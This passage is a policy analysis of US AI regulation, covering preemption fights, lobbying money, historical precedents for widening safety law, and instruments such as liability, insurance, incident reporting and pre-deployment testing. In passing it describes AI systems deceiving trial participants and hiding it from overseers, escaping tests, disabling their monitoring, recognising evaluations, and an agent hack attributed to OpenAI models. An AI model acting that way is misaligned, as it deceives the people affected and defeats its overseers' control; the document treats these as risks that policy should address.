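Whether that exchange would reduce catastrophic risk depends on what the federal system does and how long it blocks state laws on development. Bullock makes a good case for federal capacity, since no state could run a national auditing system and officials need years of practice before an emergency. But Brad Carson, who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the draft sets a ceiling on state laws instead of a floor. At the pace METR currently measures, models' time horizons would grow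 about a thousandfold in those three years, and no state could respond with a new law on development. Mainly for this reason, Bullock concludes that the draft would do more harm than good as written.

By late November, House plans would instead have set a federal minimum and kept stronger state laws in force. That would remove most of Carson's objection. It would also give the industry much less of what it wanted from a national law, so companies would have less reason to support the bill.

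### What the industry's money achieved

AI companies and their investors spent heavily on this fight. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block* cites a Forbes account of a $150 million struggle over state AI laws, in which Carson's group, funded partly by donors concerned about safety, was a prominent defender of the laws. Leading the Future, a political group that opened in August 2025 with more than $100 million, wanted a national standard to replace state rules. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic, however, gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports AI regulation.

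Leading the Future wanted a federal law preempting state AI laws, but none appears to have passed by early December, after the midterms, and the three frontier laws remain on the books. Spending also failed to ease voters' concerns about data centers, which they opposed in nearly all of November's local votes.

It is much harder to tell whether the spending changed who won seats. Political groups often back candidates who are already ahead, so a high success rate would be weak evidence. Spending can also influence legislation without changing an election result, if a legislator drops a bill for fear of becoming the next target. The new Congress's votes on preemption will provide better evidence.

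The industry's clearest successes came from ordinary lobbying before the midterm year. California's legislators dropped mandatory audits in September 2025, and Hochul reached an agreement to rewrite the RAISE Act that December. Few voters would have noticed either change, whereas overriding child-safety laws would have been widely reported.

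## Whether laws on visible harms lead to frontier rules

Campaigners for frontier rules could try to build on the popularity of child-safety laws by winning a narrow law against a harm that angers voters, then extending it later. On one view, which we can call the widening argument, this works because narrow laws lead to broader ones. The opposing view, the displacement argument, is that narrow laws satisfy the demand for regulation and leave less support for frontier rules.

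### How a narrow law might widen

The widening argument has four steps:

1. A visible harm draws public attention to AI.
2. Legislators respond with a law, and someone has to enforce it. A regulator gains staff, money and knowledge of the companies.
3. The campaign leaves allies behind, such as parents' groups and legislators who have made AI their subject.
4. When another danger appears, amending the law is easier than starting again, so the regulator's powers spread from products to the models behind them.

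Research on "focusing events" supports the first step. In *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, Birkland and Schwaeble (2019) use the term for sudden, rare and harmful events that expose a policy failure and mobilize people to fix it. They add that such events work differently in different fields. In *After Disaster*, Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents to explain why only some change policy.

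The political scientist John Kingdon explained why attention alone isn't enough to change policy. His theory, as Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) summarizes it, has three "streams": a problem that policymakers recognize, a workable proposal, and a favourable political climate. When the three come together, a policy window opens, often briefly. Kingdon also thought success could spill over into neighbouring fields, because politicians repeat a formula that worked and advocates reuse their coalition. For example, Congress deregulated airlines in 1978, then trucking and railways in 1980.

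The later steps depend on institutions. *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics*, by Baumgartner and Jones, describes how feedback creates, destroys and changes policy institutions as issues come and go. An agency created when attention peaks can outlast that attention, but the theory does not imply that its powers will grow in any particular direction.

### How a narrow law might use up demand

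The displacement argument starts from the same burst of attention:

1. Public attention fades, whether or not the problem does.
2. Legislators want credit for acting, and a narrow law earns most of that credit at little cost.
3. Once it has passed, they can answer further demands by pointing to it, and companies can say that they comply.
4. Committee time is scarce, so hours spent on the narrow bill are not available for a frontier bill.

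Anthony Downs set out the first premise in 1972 as the "issue-attention cycle". Experts worry about a problem that the public ignores. A crisis then causes alarm and enthusiasm for a solution, but interest declines as people realise what the solution would cost. Finally the issue enters "a twilight realm of lesser attention" (Downs, quoted by Matthew Cahn). *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested the idea on American government and found that organizational activity peaked during or immediately after the period of greatest public concern. Reformers therefore have little time to decide what a new office may do.

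The theory of symbolic policy supports the second and third premises. Murray Edelman argued in 1964 that regulation often reassures the unorganized public while organized interests get the tangible benefits. The public calms down because a law exists, and few people check what it does. Cahn adds that symbolic action works better when it fits widespread personal experience. An age check on a chatbot does, since parents can see it on the screen, but an audit of an unreleased model would reassure hardly anyone, even if it were useful.

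In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, headlines about extinction did not make people worry less about present harms. This is evidence against displacement in people's minds, but it doesn't test the fourth premise, which is about the legislature's schedule.

Both arguments rest on the premise that attention fades, but they differ on whether it leaves behind an office with powers that legislators can extend or a law that lets legislators turn to other issues.

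### "Policy demand" and movement drift

Trippenbach and colleagues think that complaints about AI's effects on jobs, relationships and mental health add up to "policy demand", because a politician who hears from many constituencies has more reason to act against a powerful industry. Measures prompted by chatbot suicides could include testing before release, independent audits, liability and whistleblower protection, all of which would also help against catastrophic risks. As a precedent, they cite environmental policy, where campaigns on air quality, biodiversity and energy eventually became one agenda.

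Laws on visible harms could plausibly lead to frontier rules, but not necessarily. Campaigns for such laws could stall at age limits or symbolic bans, or provoke the industry into organising against them. The message experiment can't show whether these laws lead to frontier rules, because it didn't follow what legislators did next.

California has already tried something close to their proposal. According to Transformer's *Why pressure on AI child safety could also address frontier risks*, the original version of AB 1064, the children's chatbot bill, would have required developers to have their products audited for safety. Legislators weakened it before Governor Newsom's veto. Danny Weiss of Common Sense Media, which lobbied for the stronger version, compared the audit to crash-testing a child's car seat. The comparison is persuasive for chatbots, but auditors who checked how a model talks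 to a 12-year-old would learn nothing about its ability to design a pathogen unless the law required them to test for it. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, would prefer federal audits of frontier companies, with risks to children included in those audits.

Anton Leicht, who favours subsidising junior jobs, doubts that a broad movement would keep asking for the right things. His *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* argues that movements hold together around vague ideas and specific demands. Useful demands on AI change with the technology, but supporters often treat such changes as betrayal. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design because everyone could count the deaths, whereas a fall in extinction risk can't be counted. Some apparent victories also make things worse, such as a company keeping a dangerous model for internal use. Members therefore drift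 toward related causes with clearer goals and bigger lobbies, and politicians can satisfy them with rules that do little for safety.

There are signs of this drift. Senator Sanders talked at length about extinction when he announced the bill to halt data center construction. But his co-sponsor, Representative Ocasio-Cortez, used the word "existential" for immigration enforcement, deepfakes and electricity costs, according to Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem*. The article calls safety a "very junior partner" in the coalition. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* is also skeptical that parents, unions, data center opponents and safety experts can unite, since they disagree about what the threat is.

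But drift is a loss only if there is a better alternative. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First argues that Congress will legislate on AI anyway and that organized constituencies will decide what the law contains, so safety campaigners who stay away will have no part in that decision. They may not have much influence to lose, since extinction comes last in tests of what moves people.

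Leicht doesn't reject popular causes altogether. He prefers narrow groups that speak for a real constituency, and his example is Encode, a youth organization that worked on laws against child-abuse imagery. Encode was also one of the three groups behind SB 53. This is a small example of an organization widening its work from a visible harm to a frontier law, although no deepfake law was itself expanded into one.

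Leicht and Trippenbach's team largely agree on child safety. In *AI & Child Safety*, Leicht warns that age gates would absorb the political momentum and shift blame away from developers, who could say that the system worked and the child or the parents got around it. He wants legislators to use the same moment to write rules for frontier AI. In *Against Wake-Up Calls*, he argues more generally that the first big shock may concern a marginal harm, and that by the time a more important one arrives, politicians will have taken their positions and drafted their laws.

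### Drugs, reactors and chemicals

American drug law is the best example of a narrow law leading to a broader one. The 1906 law dealt mainly with false labels and adulterated products. In 1937 a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide, made with a poisonous solvent, killed more than 100 people. Officials could seize it only because an "elixir" was supposed to contain alcohol and this one didn't. Congress had been considering a stronger law since 1933, and in 1938 it required companies to show that a new drug was safe before they sold it.

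The next extension grew out of a complaint about drug prices. Senator Estes Kefauver began hearings on the drug industry in 1959, but by the summer of 1962 other senators had cut much of his bill. That July the *Washington Post* reported that Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had kept the sedative thalidomide off the American market. The drug had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad. Even without approval, its American distributor had supplied it to more than 1,000 doctors, who gave it to about 20,000 patients in the name of research.

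President Kennedy signed a new law in October, less than three months after the story. Previously, companies could start selling a drug if the FDA didn't object in time. Now they had to prove that the drug worked and wait for the agency's approval. The law also gave the FDA authority over experiments on people. It therefore addressed the underlying hazard, including in the testing before sale, when Americans had taken thalidomide. The law left out Kefauver's measures on prices.

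US drug law took 56 years and two disasters to expand from rules on labels to rules on clinical trials. Both times, a regulator already existed, a bill was waiting, and the product that harmed people was exactly the kind the bill covered. A deepfake scandal is much less closely connected to loss of control than those disasters were to the drug bills.

The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania killed no one, but it led to new safety rules. On March 28, a valve stuck open, operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the reactor core melted. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stopped licensing new reactors for most of a year. It then required better training, clearer control rooms and tested emergency plans, and the industry set up its own institute to inspect plants and share lessons. These measures addressed the causes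 of the accident, including the failure to share warnings between plants. The same kind of valve had stuck open 18 months earlier at Davis-Besse, a similar plant in Ohio, and operators there had made the same mistake, but the warning never reached the crew in Pennsylvania.

Leicht argues that near misses have almost no political effect. Davis-Besse supports that claim, but Three Mile Island contradicts it. The difference was that about 140,000 people fled their homes around Three Mile Island, while hardly anyone outside the industry heard about Davis-Besse. In public visibility, the Hugging Face hack is closer to Three Mile Island than to the many failures that AI companies catch in private. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could act quickly because it already had the power to stop a reactor. No American agency has the power to stop the training of an AI model.

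Chemical safety fits the displacement argument better. In 1976, after years of alarm about PCBs, a group of toxic industrial chemicals, Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act. It banned the manufacture of PCBs by name but left some 62,000 other chemicals on the market without requiring tests. To restrict any of them, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to meet a burden of proof so heavy that a court threw out most of its asbestos ban in 1991. The EPA's powers over this wider hazard stayed weak until Congress rewrote the law in 2016. This history fits the displacement argument but doesn't prove it, because Congress had been debating the bill since 1971 and might have passed nothing without the alarm about PCBs.

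The US response to the Bhopal disaster began with disclosure, as SB 53 does. In December 1984 a leak of methyl isocyanate from a Union Carbide plant in India killed thousands of people. In 1986 Congress made American companies report which hazardous chemicals they stored and released. In 1990 it added duties to prevent accidents, and the EPA made companies file their risk plans by June 1999. So a disclosure law can come before a stronger one, but in this case the process took over 14 years. No law required the most basic remedy, which was to replace the chemical, and a West Virginia plant that Union Carbide had once owned kept large stocks of it until about 2011.

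We can't estimate from these cases how often narrow laws widen, because people are more likely to remember disasters that led to laws than disasters that didn't. In these cases, laws covered the larger danger when the visible harm had the same cause and when someone had already prepared a general remedy, which suggests that both conditions help. Break-ins by escaped AI agents meet the first condition far better than deepfakes or electricity bills do.

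### What would count as evidence in AI

One test is whether legislators who passed laws on deepfakes or chatbots later backed frontier bills. Ordinary votes are useless for this. The House passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act almost unanimously, so nearly any member who later supports a frontier bill will have voted for it. Sponsors are more informative, provided we compare them with similar legislators who did not sponsor such a law:

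effect = (A₁ − A₀) − (B₁ − B₀)

Here A is the share of sponsors who back frontier bills and B is the share of the comparison group who do, before (0) and after (1) the narrow law. If support rose from 10% to 25% among sponsors and from 5% to 12% in the comparison group, the estimated effect would be 15 − 7 = 8 percentage points. A positive effect would be evidence of widening and a negative effect would be evidence of displacement, although sponsors might also have become more interested in AI for other reasons.

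Nobody appears to have made this comparison, and the best-known examples point in different directions. Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar sponsored the TAKE IT DOWN Act and later joined the Senate's talks on blocking unsafe models. Their interest may have widened from visible harms to frontier rules, but Cruz chairs the committee responsible for much of AI policy and would probably have taken part anyway. He also canceled a session on AI legislation to concentrate on child safety, so in that case child safety displaced other work on AI. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal proposed licensing advanced AI in 2023 and introduced their frontier bill in September 2025, a month before the GUARD Act, so their concern with children can't have caused their support for frontier rules.

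The volume of child-safety bills is weaker evidence. Hyperdimensional's *On AI and Children* describes dozens of state bills in one year and predicts well over 100 in the next. Only three states have frontier laws. The child-safety bills took up legislators' time, but most of the states might never have considered a frontier bill even without them.

Utah's HB 286, sponsored by the Republican state representative Doug Fiefia, would have required large developers to publish plans for both catastrophic risks and risks to children. According to Transformer's *The White House’s risky war on the Utah AI bill*, the White House declared itself "categorically opposed" to the bill in February 2026, although Trump's executive order had exempted child safety from preemption. Utah is not among the three states with frontier laws. Attaching frontier requirements to a popular cause did not protect them,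 and it may have deprived the child-safety provisions of the protection they would have had on their own.

The other test is whether regulators created or strengthened for visible harms also receive powers over frontier models. So far, American legislators have mostly given the two jobs to different agencies. California's chatbot operators will report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, while its frontier developers report to the Office of Emergency Services. The FTC enforces the TAKE IT DOWN Act, but the FRONTIER Act would give the duties it creates to a new official in the Commerce Department. Britain's Online Safety Act is being extended to chatbots, apparently without giving Ofcom any power over frontier capabilities. The EU went in the opposite order, adding its ban on nudification tools to an AI Act that already covered the most capable models.

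State attorneys general are the main exception. The eight who sued OpenAI in October addressed both harm to teenagers and self-improving models, and they did not need a legislature to assign them new responsibilities.

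## Policies that address both public grievances and catastrophic risk

Legislators can write a single law that addresses both a harm people already complain about and a driver of catastrophe, rather than pass a narrow law and hope that it is expanded later. Developer liability, incident reporting, whistleblower protection, independent testing, conditional permits for data centers and taxes on compute could all serve both purposes. Whether they would depends largely on what triggers each requirement.

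### Liability and what a company can pay

Parents who blame a chatbot for a child's death often want compensation, and liability can provide it. If they sue and show that the developer's system caused the harm, and usually also that the developer was careless, a court orders the developer to pay. Other developers then take more care, which counteracts the competitive pressure to cut testing short.

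*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) argues that liability corrects the basic problem with frontier AI, which is that developers impose risks on other people without paying for them. Weil prefers strict liability, under which victims don't have to prove carelessness. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Tsalidis, 2026), a model bill from the Future of Life Institute, would apply strict liability to catastrophic harm from frontier models. The Trump administration also prefers liability to new rules. But *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that few precedents settle whether the developer or the customer who deployed an AI agent must pay for damage it causes.

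Liability deters best when harms are frequent and provable, and the developer can afford the damages. Suppose a chatbot injures 50,000 people a year and each wins $100,000, the full amount of their loss. The developer pays $5 billion a year and can see claims fall as the product improves.

With a rare disaster, the company cannot pay more than it has. Its expected cost is

p × min(D, W)

where p is the chance of the disaster, D the damage and W the company's wealth. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in damage and its developer is worth $1 trillion. The expected harm to society is

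0.01 × $10 trillion = $100 billion,

but the developer's expected loss is only

0.01 × $1 trillion = $10 billion.

Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. A precaution that cost $30 billion and halved the risk would save society $50 billion in expected damage but save the developer only $5 billion, so a developer that considered only its own losses would not take it. Even the $10 billion figure assumes that courts still function after the disaster and that victims can trace the damage to one model.

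An Illinois bill that OpenAI backed in spring 2026 would weaken this incentive further. According to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026), SB 3444 would protect developers from civil suits over events that kill or seriously injure 100 or more people. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) adds that a developer would qualify only if it had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. A developer that published the reports but was careless could therefore be sued over a single death and still be protected from suits over an event that killed 100 people.

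### What compulsory insurance adds

Compulsory insurance requires a developer to buy a policy before deploying a dangerous model, so the developer pays something before any disaster. The insurer examines the company, sets a premium, and can demand precautions or refuse cover. If the model causes harm, the insurer pays victims up to the policy's limit. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, gives the example of nuclear power, where the insurer employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and bases its premiums partly on what they find. Trout works for an AI insurer and so has an interest in the idea, but acknowledges its limits.

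The most cover one company can buy appears to be about $20 billion, which would add only 2% to what the trillion-dollar developer could already pay. The premium would also do little to deter the developer. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects them to charge 6% to 10% of the limit for a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover, and thinks they probably won't offer limits far above $500 million unless the government intervenes. Even at 10%, a $2 billion policy would cost $200 million a year, compared with an expected harm of $100 billion. Most of the benefit would have to come from the insurer's inspections and its power to refuse cover.

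A badly designed mandate would lose that benefit too. If legislators required many AI businesses to carry about $100 million of cover and let insurers choose the exclusions, the policies would almost certainly exclude biological weapons and attacks on critical infrastructure. The largest developers could use their own insurance subsidiaries, which would have little reason to challenge their parent companies. Trout would instead require only the few frontier developers to buy cover of about $2 billion or more from an outside insurer that covers specific catastrophes. But such a policy would pay nothing to the family of an injured teenager, so a law meant to serve both purposes would need a separate layer of ordinary cover.

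Insurers are unlikely to offer any of this unprompted. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) describes them pulling back from AI. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, Trout and Kvist, 2026) proposes a mutual insurer, owned by its policyholders. The insurer would enforce standards, review incidents and pool safety research, and each developer would lose money when another was careless.

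Trout and Weil disagree about how far to copy nuclear law. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 made reactor operators buy insurance but capped their liability. Trout's earlier paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), recommends a cap for AI because it helps keep the risk insurable. Weil objects that a cap leaves the public with the worst risks, and that nobody knows how to make highly capable AI safe the way engineers can make a reactor safe. Weil has the better case on deterrence, though in a $10 trillion disaster the company's wealth would limit what it could pay even without a legal cap.

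### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil would also charge developers for catastrophes that almost happened. Imagine an AI system that runs a drug trial, tricks people into taking part and hides this from its overseers. The drug does $100,000 of harm to each of 100 participants, or $10 million in total. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm was

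0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion,

so each participant would receive another $20 million in punitive damages.

A large developer could pay that. But the award makes the developer bear the whole risk only if a near miss was certain to happen and reach court. The trillion-dollar developer described earlier bears $10 billion of a $100 billion risk, so punitive damages must supply the other $90 billion. If it expects a near miss to reach court with probability q, the award has to be

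$90 billion / q.

That comes to $180 billion if q is 50% and $450 billion if q is 20%. At 5% it is $1.8 trillion, which is more than the company is worth, so punitive damages then fail for the same reason as ordinary ones. *The limits of liability* (Weil, 2024) accepts that the method doesn't work for dangers that are unlikely to come with a warning.

American law is another obstacle. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and in 2003 the Supreme Court indicated that these damages should rarely exceed nine times the compensation. In Weil's example they are 200 times the compensation. A legislature could change the requirement of malice or recklessness, but not the limit on size, which comes from the Constitution.

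The Hugging Face hack is close to the cases Weil has in mind. Booth (2026) notes in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that the hack's immediate consequences were limited and that similar behavior inside a hospital or power grid could have been much worse. But California is seeking OpenAI's profits in its suit over the hack, so the court may never have to put a dollar value on the harm that could have happened.

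Other proposals try to find more money or charge for the risk in advance:

- Oxford Law Blogs (2025) outlines shared liability among rival developers. If five companies worth $1 trillion each had to cover the damage, their combined expected loss would be $50 billion, and four of them would have a reason to watch the fifth.
- *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) would have the government insure what private companies won't and charge premiums based on risk. In the example, a fair premium would be $100 billion. If officials put the chance at 0.01%, it would be $1 billion, so everything would depend on an estimate that experts dispute.
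- AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) favors catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose their money if a defined disaster occurs. They would presumably demand higher interest from a careless developer.

Liability also does little about the race between developers. Weil gives the example of a company that publishes details of its model, helping weaker rivals catch up and pushing the leaders to take less care. No court would hold the company responsible for a rival's accident. Foreign developers may have no assets for a court to seize, and many governments are immune from suits.

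### Incident reporting

An incident reporting system could address complaints about harmful chatbots and fears of hacking, as well as two drivers of catastrophic risk, misalignment and weak security. A company that detects something dangerous would tell a government office within a set time. The office would rank the reports by urgency, warn other companies that might have the same problem and look for patterns. Such a system might have prevented the Three Mile Island accident, where operators never received the warning from the Davis-Besse plant. In the July attack, Hugging Face reported to local police before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible, according to Booth.

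Whether an incident-reporting system helps prevent catastrophe depends on which events companies must report. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the expert report that informed SB 53, recommended that developers and users report incidents after deployment. A system limited to these reports would miss most of what happens inside a laboratory.

| Event | System for consumer complaints | System that also covers internal deployment |
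|---|---|---|
| A chatbot encourages a teenager to hurt himself | Recorded if he or a parent complains | Recorded |
| An agent escapes a test and nobody is hurt | Missed | Recorded |
| A thief copies a model's weights | Missed | Recorded, if the developer notices |
| A model used by staff switches off its monitoring | Missed | Recorded, if the developer notices |

SB 53 covers some internal events, but often only if they cause an injury. The law did not apply to OpenAI's hack, which state senator Scott Wiener called a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). On October 9, after Anthropic revealed a breach, a federal task force told developers that they "must immediately disclose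 incidents involving their models". Eastland notes that the task force did not specify the consequences of failing to do so.

A better trigger would be any event in which a model defeats a safeguard, whether or not anyone is hurt. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) lists explicit coverage of near misses and precursors as one criterion for a reporting system. Regulators would also need a common reporting form, since *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) found that organizations define, monitor and report incidents inconsistently.

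Regular reports on internal use can reveal danger before an incident. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) suggests that developers examine the means, motive and opportunity of two threats, a misbehaving AI and a malicious insider. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) recommends reporting on a fixed schedule, because reports tied to product launches don't cover models that the company never sells.

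The main weakness of incident reporting is that companies must notice an incident and admit to it, knowing that a plaintiff may use the report against them. Aviation offers a partial solution. American pilots who report an accidental violation to a confidential NASA system within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. An AI law could similarly reduce fines for companies that report incidents promptly, while still letting victims sue.

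### Whistleblower protection

Whistleblower protections make it safer for employees to reveal what a company leaves out of its reports. Frances Haugen revealed such information to parents worried about Instagram, and a researcher could do the same for a dangerous model that nobody outside the company has seen. These protections therefore address both hidden misalignment and the competitive pressure to ignore bad test results.

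The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect employees who tell a manager, a regulator or Congress about a security weakness or a serious danger to the public. If the company retaliated, the employee could complain to the Department of Labor, then go to federal court if the department took too long. An employee who won could get the job back with double back pay. Companies could not use contracts to remove these rights. That matters because until 2024 OpenAI's exit agreements threatened departing staff with the loss of their shares if they criticized the company. The bill does not appear to have become law.

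SB 53 is much narrower, since it protects only employees who manage the risk of critical incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) attributes this narrow eligibility to late amendments. SB 53 might not protect an engineer who came across an alarming log by chance. Even a broader law would help only if the official who received the warning could act on it. It would also help less as AI takes over research, because fewer people will be able to notice a problem.

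### Independent testing at two points

Parents want someone other than the company to check a chatbot before children use it. The same law could require tests for dangerous abilities, and require some of them before the company's own staff use the model widely:

1. The developer notifies a licensed tester when a model passes a threshold of compute or capability.
2. Before major internal use, such as letting the model write code for its successor, the tester checks whether it can hack, escape or evade monitoring.
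3. Before release, the tester also checks how it treats teenagers and whether it makes sexual images of real people.
4. A regulator can stop the model at either point.

Such tests would address misuse, misalignment and the acceleration of AI research. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) includes independent evaluation, and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would ban companies from deploying untested models. OpenAI already reviews its models before staff use them and again before release, so a law could turn an existing company procedure into an outside check.

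Tests can still miss dangers when a model recognizes that it is being tested, or when testers go easy on the companies that pay them. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* suggests copying car insurance. Car insurers pay for crashes, so they fund an institute that rates cars and want its ratings to be accurate. If AI developers had to carry insurance, their insurers would want accurate tests too. But an insurer with a $2 billion limit loses no more from a $10 trillion disaster than from a $2 billion one, so a regulator should still choose the tests for the worst dangers.

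### Data center permits with safety conditions

A data center permit could require the center's owner to protect model weights as well as pay for power lines. This would protect residents from higher bills and give the state some control over theft of the weights and unsafe training. The owner would disclose who will use the site and whether they will train frontier models there. A specialist agency would check the site's security and safety plan. The grid operator would connect the site only after the agency approved it, and the owner would need a new approval if the site's use changed.

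Utilities already do something similar. Hydro-Québec, Quebec's power company, has a separate category for customers who mine cryptocurrency, so its terms of supply depend partly on what the computers are used for. In the United States, Senator Markey has proposed a federal "certificate of public interest" for data centers. His office says data centers would have to meet energy, environmental and economic standards, pay for new grid infrastructure and bring new clean energy. The certificate has no conditions on AI safety or the security of model weights, but Congress could add them.

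Frontier developers' compute grows so fast that conditions on new sites would cover most of it fairly soon. Sites that already have building permits might escape the conditions for two years while construction continues, so attaching them to the grid connection would be better. Companies could still avoid the conditions by generating their own power or building abroad. Officials would also hesitate to enforce the conditions by disconnecting a site once hospitals and banks depended on it.

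### Taxes on compute

A tax on compute would address complaints that AI companies get rich while others lose jobs or pay higher bills, especially if the government returned the money to households. Unlike a tax on tokens sold, it could also cover the compute a company uses for its own research. Data centers would meter the hours that each type of chip runs, and the company using the chips would pay a set rate. Senator Warren's plan to tax AI companies partly on their data centers' energy use is similar.

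Suppose an hour on an advanced chip costs $2 and the tax is 10%. A developer that runs a million chips all year would owe

1,000,000 × 8,760 × $0.20 ≈ $1.75 billion.

With a fixed budget, it could afford about 9% less compute. If its compute grows fourfold a year, the resulting delay is

ln(1.1) / ln(4) ≈ 0.07 years, or 25 days.

A six-month delay would require a tax that doubled the price of compute. Even then, a developer running safety tests would pay the same rate as one training a dangerous model, unless the law exempted such tests. Weil compares AI with carbon emissions, where officials can estimate the damage from each extra ton. Officials have no comparable figure for an extra hour of computing, so compute taxes seem better suited to raising money than to reducing danger.

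### Objections to combining the two

A bill that covers teen suicide, model weights and electricity prices will go to more committees and attract more opponents than a narrower one. Democrats in Congress have kept some of these subjects apart. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that, on the same day, a House Democrat released a draft bill to make suing AI developers easier and a senior Senate Democrat presented a separate plan for catastrophic risks. Legislators can reduce the problem by combining only the measures that help with both public grievances and catastrophic risk, such as a reporting office or protection for employees, and leaving the detailed rules in separate bills.

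Combining causes can also weaken a coalition. Utah's combined bill drew White House opposition, although federal policy had exempted child-safety laws. Conditional permits may be the hardest to sell, because they let the company build and many data center opponents want the permit refused. But child-safety and frontier-safety groups have stayed united against preemption when each thought its own laws were in danger. They can support the same clause without agreeing on the main threat, as long as it helps both.

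Rules written for one purpose can also serve another badly. OpenAI's estimate implies that about 1.2 million ChatGPT users a week show signs of suicidal planning. If one in a thousand led to an incident report, officials would receive 1,200 such reports a week and might overlook a report of an escaped AI agent. Separate queues and specialist staff would largely solve this problem. Conditional permits need the same division of labor, because an environmental official can't judge whether a company's model weights are secure.

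Trout also worries that private inspectors could leave the government with too little expertise of its own. Insurers have sometimes helped public regulation, for instance by lobbying for compulsory airbags. But their knowledge of AI would be proprietary, so the government would still need its own experts on the dangers that insurers exclude from coverage.

### The six instruments compared

| Instrument | Grievance it answers | Driver it acts on | What makes it cover internal deployment | Main weakness |
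|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability with compulsory insurance | Injuries from chatbots and other products | Competitive pressure, weak testing | Insurance required before internal use | Damage larger than a company or insurer can pay for |
| Incident reporting | Harmful chatbots, hacking | Misalignment, weak security | Near misses count without an injury | Companies must notice incidents and admit to them |
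| Whistleblower protection | Hidden harm to children and other users | Competitive pressure, hidden misalignment | All staff qualify, even if no law is broken | Few people know, and officials may be unable to act |
| Independent testing | Unsafe chatbots, sexual deepfakes | Misuse, misalignment, faster AI research | A test before major internal use | Models recognize tests; testers may be lenient |
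| Conditional data center permits | Electricity bills, local pollution | Theft, unsafe training | Conditions apply to whatever runs on the site | On-site power, existing sites and building abroad |
| Compute taxes | Job losses, unfair profits, electricity bills | Fast capability growth | The tax covers the company's own use | Small delays; careful developers pay too |
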